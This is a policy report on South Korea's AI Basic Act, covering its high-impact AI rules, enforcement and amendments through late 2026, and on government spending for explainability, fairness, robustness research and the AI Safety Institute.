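The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which combined 19 bills, on 26 December 2024. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) is responsible for the law, which was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The strategy's timetable called for rules on high-risk AI to be in operation in 2025, so they took effect three weeks late.

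| 2021 strategy | AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- |
| Define high-risk AI | Defines "high-impact AI" by field, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loans |
| Require notice to users | Requires it for high-impact AI and for generative AI |
| Study a right to an explanation | Companies must plan how to explain results, as far as is technically possible |
| Study rights to refuse and object | Creates neither |
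| Introduce social impact assessment | Companies must make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Start voluntary certification | Keeps it voluntary; public bodies should give certified high-impact products priority |
| Consider a government certificate | Creates none |

Companies that provide high-impact AI must also manage risks, arrange for human supervision and keep records. Some of the law's requirements were not in the 2021 strategy. Companies must label the output of generative AI, with clearer labels for realistic images, video and sound. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties.

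Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explained in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that companies must work out for themselves whether their product counts as high-impact before offering it, and can ask MSIT for a ruling if they are unsure. He also noted that using AI for its own internal work does not by itself make a firm an "AI business" under the Act.

That distinction affects the rejected job applicant from the discussion of the 2020 standards. The company selling the hiring software is an AI business, and the employer is its user. The seller must therefore notify the employer, but the Act does not clearly require anyone to notify the applicant. The Act recognises her as an "affected person" and states, as a general principle, that such people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but it gives her no procedure for demanding one from the employer.

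She may do better under privacy law. The March 2023 amendment to the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011) added Article 37-2, which lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, with some exceptions, and ask for an explanation. The article covers only fully automated decisions, so an employer whose recruiter reviews the software's ranking and makes the final choice can argue that it does not apply, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking. The part of the 2021 strategy closest to what the civic groups wanted has only partly become law, and mostly outside the AI Basic Act.

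### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Basic Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won for failing to give the required notice, failing to appoint a representative in Korea where a foreign company must have one, or ignoring an MSIT order to stop or correct a violation. Scatter Lab's total penalty for eight violations of the older privacy law was more than three times as high.

Before the Act took effect, MSIT promised a grace period on fines of at least a year, which runs until at least January 2027. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that the cloud company AWS thinks this first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, could serve as a reference for other countries. AWS sells AI services in Korea and has an interest in light enforcement, but companies do seem to need the guidance. By late September 2026, MSIT's help desk for the Act had received 461 online enquiries,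 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Despite detailed guidelines, companies remained unsure how to label AI output and what counts as high-impact.

Parliament has kept changing the law. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, some of which would expand regulation while others would reduce it. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security. Another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. A bill from the small Progressive Party would add AI that assigns work or manages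 staff to the high-impact category, so that current employees would be protected as well as job applicants.

Other ministries are also writing AI rules into their own laws. On 6 November 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, said the committee would set a common direction for this legislation, centred on the AI Basic Act. ETNews reported that he wanted companies to be able to predict the rules and the public to feel safe. Two months earlier, as the government prepared AI agents for welfare and other public services, speakers at an administrative law conference demanded that officials be able to explain decisions made with AI and that citizens be able to object to them, according to ETNews.

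## How much money went to ethics and trust?

The government first assigned money to the ethics track in the 2021 trust strategy, and only to its technical research. The ministries listed about 29.5 billion won of research already under way and 65 billion won (about 58 million dollars) of new projects for 2022–2026. They gave no cost for the guidebook, verification, certification, impact assessments, ethics courses, checklists or public forum.

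### Research already under way

The largest existing project had 18.47 billion won for 2017–2021 to work on explainable AI. By 2021, researchers were trying out the results on medical images, where the software shows what a diagnosis is based on, and on financial forecasts. Another had 5.01 billion won for 2019–2022 to work on fairness. Researchers at KAIST, a science and technology university, were developing ways to detect and reduce bias in AI for hiring, medicine and credit ratings.

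Research on robustness received less money. Researchers had 1.365 billion won for 2018–2020 to study how attackers deceive AI systems and how to detect the attempts early. A 4.65 billion won project that began in 2020 was meant to find weaknesses in machine-learning models automatically. The ministries dated it 2020–2027 but also described it as lasting three years, so its budget comes to about 1.6 billion won a year if it ran for three years, or 0.6 billion if it ran for eight.

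Three of these four projects, with about 84% of the money, began before the government adopted the 2019 strategy and would have existed without it. The ministries considered Korea's technical base weak and cited larger programmes abroad. For example, DARPA, the American defence research agency, had 183 billion won over 2017–2021 for work on transparent, robust and safe AI. That is about six times the Korean total, although the ministries chose what to count in each country.

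### What the new projects were meant to build

| Field | Existing research | New project, 2022–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | 18.47 billion won | 45 billion won |
| Fairness | 5.01 billion won | 20 billion won |
| Robustness | 6.015 billion won | Still being planned |

In the older explainability project, researchers had to design a model from the start to produce explanations, which were useful mainly to developers. The new project aimed to build a "plug-and-play" component that a company could add to a finished model. The component would write reports for experts or explain a result in conversation, adapting the explanation to the user. The ministries gave the example of an insurer's AI loss adjuster, which would analyse a road accident, decide how to divide the blame and write a report giving its reasons.

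Companies have good reason to want this because they could keep the models they already use. But a component added afterwards can produce a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached its result. A driver could check whether the explanation made sense but not whether it was true, so someone would have to test the explanations as well as the decisions.

The older fairness tools used a measure of bias that researchers had fixed in advance for each field, and removed the bias by correcting the data and retraining the model on all of it. The new system would identify possible sources of bias from the relevant rules, including the 2020 ethics standards, and retrain on part of the data or change part of the algorithm. An employer that revised its hiring criteria every year could keep the same software, because it would adjust itself at low cost. But the ethics standards do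 not define bias, so either the developers would have to choose a definition or the system would in effect set one.

For robustness, the ministries gave the example of an image classifier that identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after someone added a small amount of noise. Existing research dealt with such attacks on one kind of input at a time. The new project was meant to defend systems that combine images, sound and location, such as robots, against attackers who could interfere with several inputs at once. In May 2021 MSIT was still planning this project and had no budget for it.

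### From an approved plan to a grant

The 45 billion and 20 billion won are the amounts that passed a preliminary feasibility study. For such a study, a ministry submits a plan with aims, a timetable and a cost. Reviewers judge whether the plan is technically sound, serves government policy and is worth the money. They can approve less than the ministry asks for, as they did with the chip programme.

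Passing the study allows a project to go ahead but does not fund it. The ministry must request each year's share in the annual budget, and the National Assembly must approve it. A funding agency then selects research teams, which spend the money over several years. Kim reported in *10-Year Investment of 450 Billion KRW to Secure Super-Gap Technology in Neuroscience* that a brain-research programme passed its study in May 2022 and was due to launch fully the following year.

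The study normally applies to projects that cost at least 50 billion won and receive at least 30 billion won from the state. Neither the explainability project nor the fairness project was that large, so they were probably parts of a bigger programme that passed the study as a whole. The trust strategy does not name that programme or give its total budget.

Part of the explainability money can be traced to a grant. MSIT selected KAIST's explainable AI centre to develop a plug-and-play platform, and KAIST said the award was 13 billion won over 57 months. Slides by KAIST and the company INEEJI, published by the Korean conference Global HR Forum, list the project period as April 2022 to December 2026, which is also 57 months.

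The grant is about 29% of the 45 billion won approved for explainability. The remaining 32 billion may have gone to other teams, or the National Assembly may have provided less than the reviewers approved. Neither the strategy nor KAIST's announcement shows which happened, who received the fairness money, or how much any team has spent.

In the slides, the researchers describe one of their methods as among the most accurate for explaining AI decisions and credit Korea with starting the first international standard on explainable AI. These are the developers' own claims about technical quality and standards. The ministries, however, wanted a component that companies would add to working products, and the slides include no count of companies that have done so.

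The government has since let some research skip the study. Asia Economy reported in August 2025 that seven projects had received exemptions, as MSIT tried to speed up research and make Korea one of the top three AI powers. By November, critics of the 2026 budget were questioning whether exempted projects were feasible and objecting to the lack of detailed plans, according to Asia Economy's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*.

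### Comparison with AI chips

The 1,009.6 billion won for AI chips also passed a feasibility study, so it is reasonable to compare it with the 65 billion won for explainability and fairness. The trust funding is about 6% of the chip total, but it covers five years, while the chip programme lasts ten. On average, the government planned to spend 13 billion won a year on the trust projects, about 13% of the roughly 101 billion a year it planned for chips.

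Even the higher figure excludes the ethics track's older research, its robustness project and everything for which the ministries gave no cost. Some of that work had its own funding. *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), a development guidebook from MSIT and TTA, came out of a separate MSIT project to lay the foundations of AI trustworthiness (인공지능 신뢰성 기반조성). Teaching, standards and certification also need staff, whose salaries may come from the general budgets of bodies such as KISDI and TTA.

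Another reason the ratio is a poor measure of the government's priorities is that chip research costs more. Chip researchers have to manufacture and test prototypes, while researchers working on bias mostly need people, data and computing time. A government that cared equally about both would still spend more on chips. The 65 billion won was a substantial sum for ethics and trust research, more than twice what the ministries had counted for the existing projects.

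### The AI Safety Institute

After the trust strategy, the government set up a public institute to evaluate the risks of powerful models. In June 2024 Bang Seung-chan, president of the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), announced that he would open it within the year. He wanted to recruit a leading expert as director, which looser staffing rules for public research institutes had made easier, according to Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, and ETRI lists it as one of its units.

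Nearly two years later, the institute had six people carrying out technical evaluations. ZDNet Korea attributed the figure to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared this with 200 evaluation staff in Britain and 34 in the United States, and reported that the Korean institute also had much less money and computing power than its counterparts in those countries and Japan. The comparison exaggerates the gap if the British figure includes managers and policy staff, but six people are still very few for a body that is supposed to keep up with every major new model.

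The institute's budget is hard to identify. MSIT announced its 2027 AI budget under four broad headings, none of which shows the institute separately.

### Trust and safety in recent budgets

Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party member of the science committee, obtained the most useful figures from MSIT. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry proposed 27.4 billion won (about 20 million dollars) for AI safety and trust in 2027. The category covers safety evaluation, red teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses, action against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessment. It makes up 0.3% of the ministry's AI budget, while models, computing and data receive 6.149 trillion won, or about 65%.

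| Budget | Safety and trust (MSIT) | Models, computing and data (MSIT) | AI across the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Not available | Not available | About 3.3 trillion won |
| 2026 | About 20 billion won | About 2.8 trillion won | 9.9 trillion won |
| 2027, proposed | 27.4 billion won | 6.1 trillion won | About 16.5 trillion won |

Several of these amounts are estimates. The two MSIT figures for 2026 follow from the growth rates 박 reported (36% for safety and trust, and 116% for models, computing and data). The 9.9 trillion won for 2026 comes from MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The 2025 amount follows from the government's proposed 206% increase for 2026, reported in MLex's *South Korea's 2026 budget sets 206 percent rise in funding*. The 2027 total is based on MSIT's 57% share of the government's AI spending,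 as reported by 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

Some officials and reporters use a larger total. In November 2026 President Lee Jae-myung promised 21.3 trillion won for 2027 (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*), but that figure covered AI, chips and data centres together.

MSIT's safety and trust category does not cover everything the trust strategy would have included. The ministry counted no spending under this heading in 2023, yet KAIST's explainability project was running that year, so the zero must partly reflect how officials classified the money. The 27.4 billion won may also leave out related work in 2027, because 서 lists technology to detect AI-driven hacking under AI models and technology, and research on deepfake crime under regional development. The series is therefore not a complete record, and it should not be added to the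 65 billion won from 2021.

Lee focused on the balance between the two categories. In 2024, MSIT budgeted 36 won for models, computing and data for every won it put into safety and trust. In the 2027 proposal, the ratio is 224 to 1. Much of the increase comes from MSIT's request for 3,850 billion won to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors. Without them, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 level.

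The institute has only six evaluators, and hiring more would cost very little compared with the processors. At 100 million won a year each, 50 additional evaluators would cost 5 billion won, or about 0.05% of the ministry's AI budget. Safety funding is growing, and evaluators need far fewer processors than the people who train models, but neither fact explains why the institute has so few evaluators.

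The National Assembly adopted the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 and kept the ministry's AI total at 9.4 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The total does not show whether the Assembly changed the 27.4 billion won proposed for safety and trust. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who directs a national AI research centre, told 김 he worried that basic technology might still receive too little, and asked the government to consider young researchers as well as catching up with foreign companies. The trust strategy had placed its explainability, fairness and robustness projects under basic technology.
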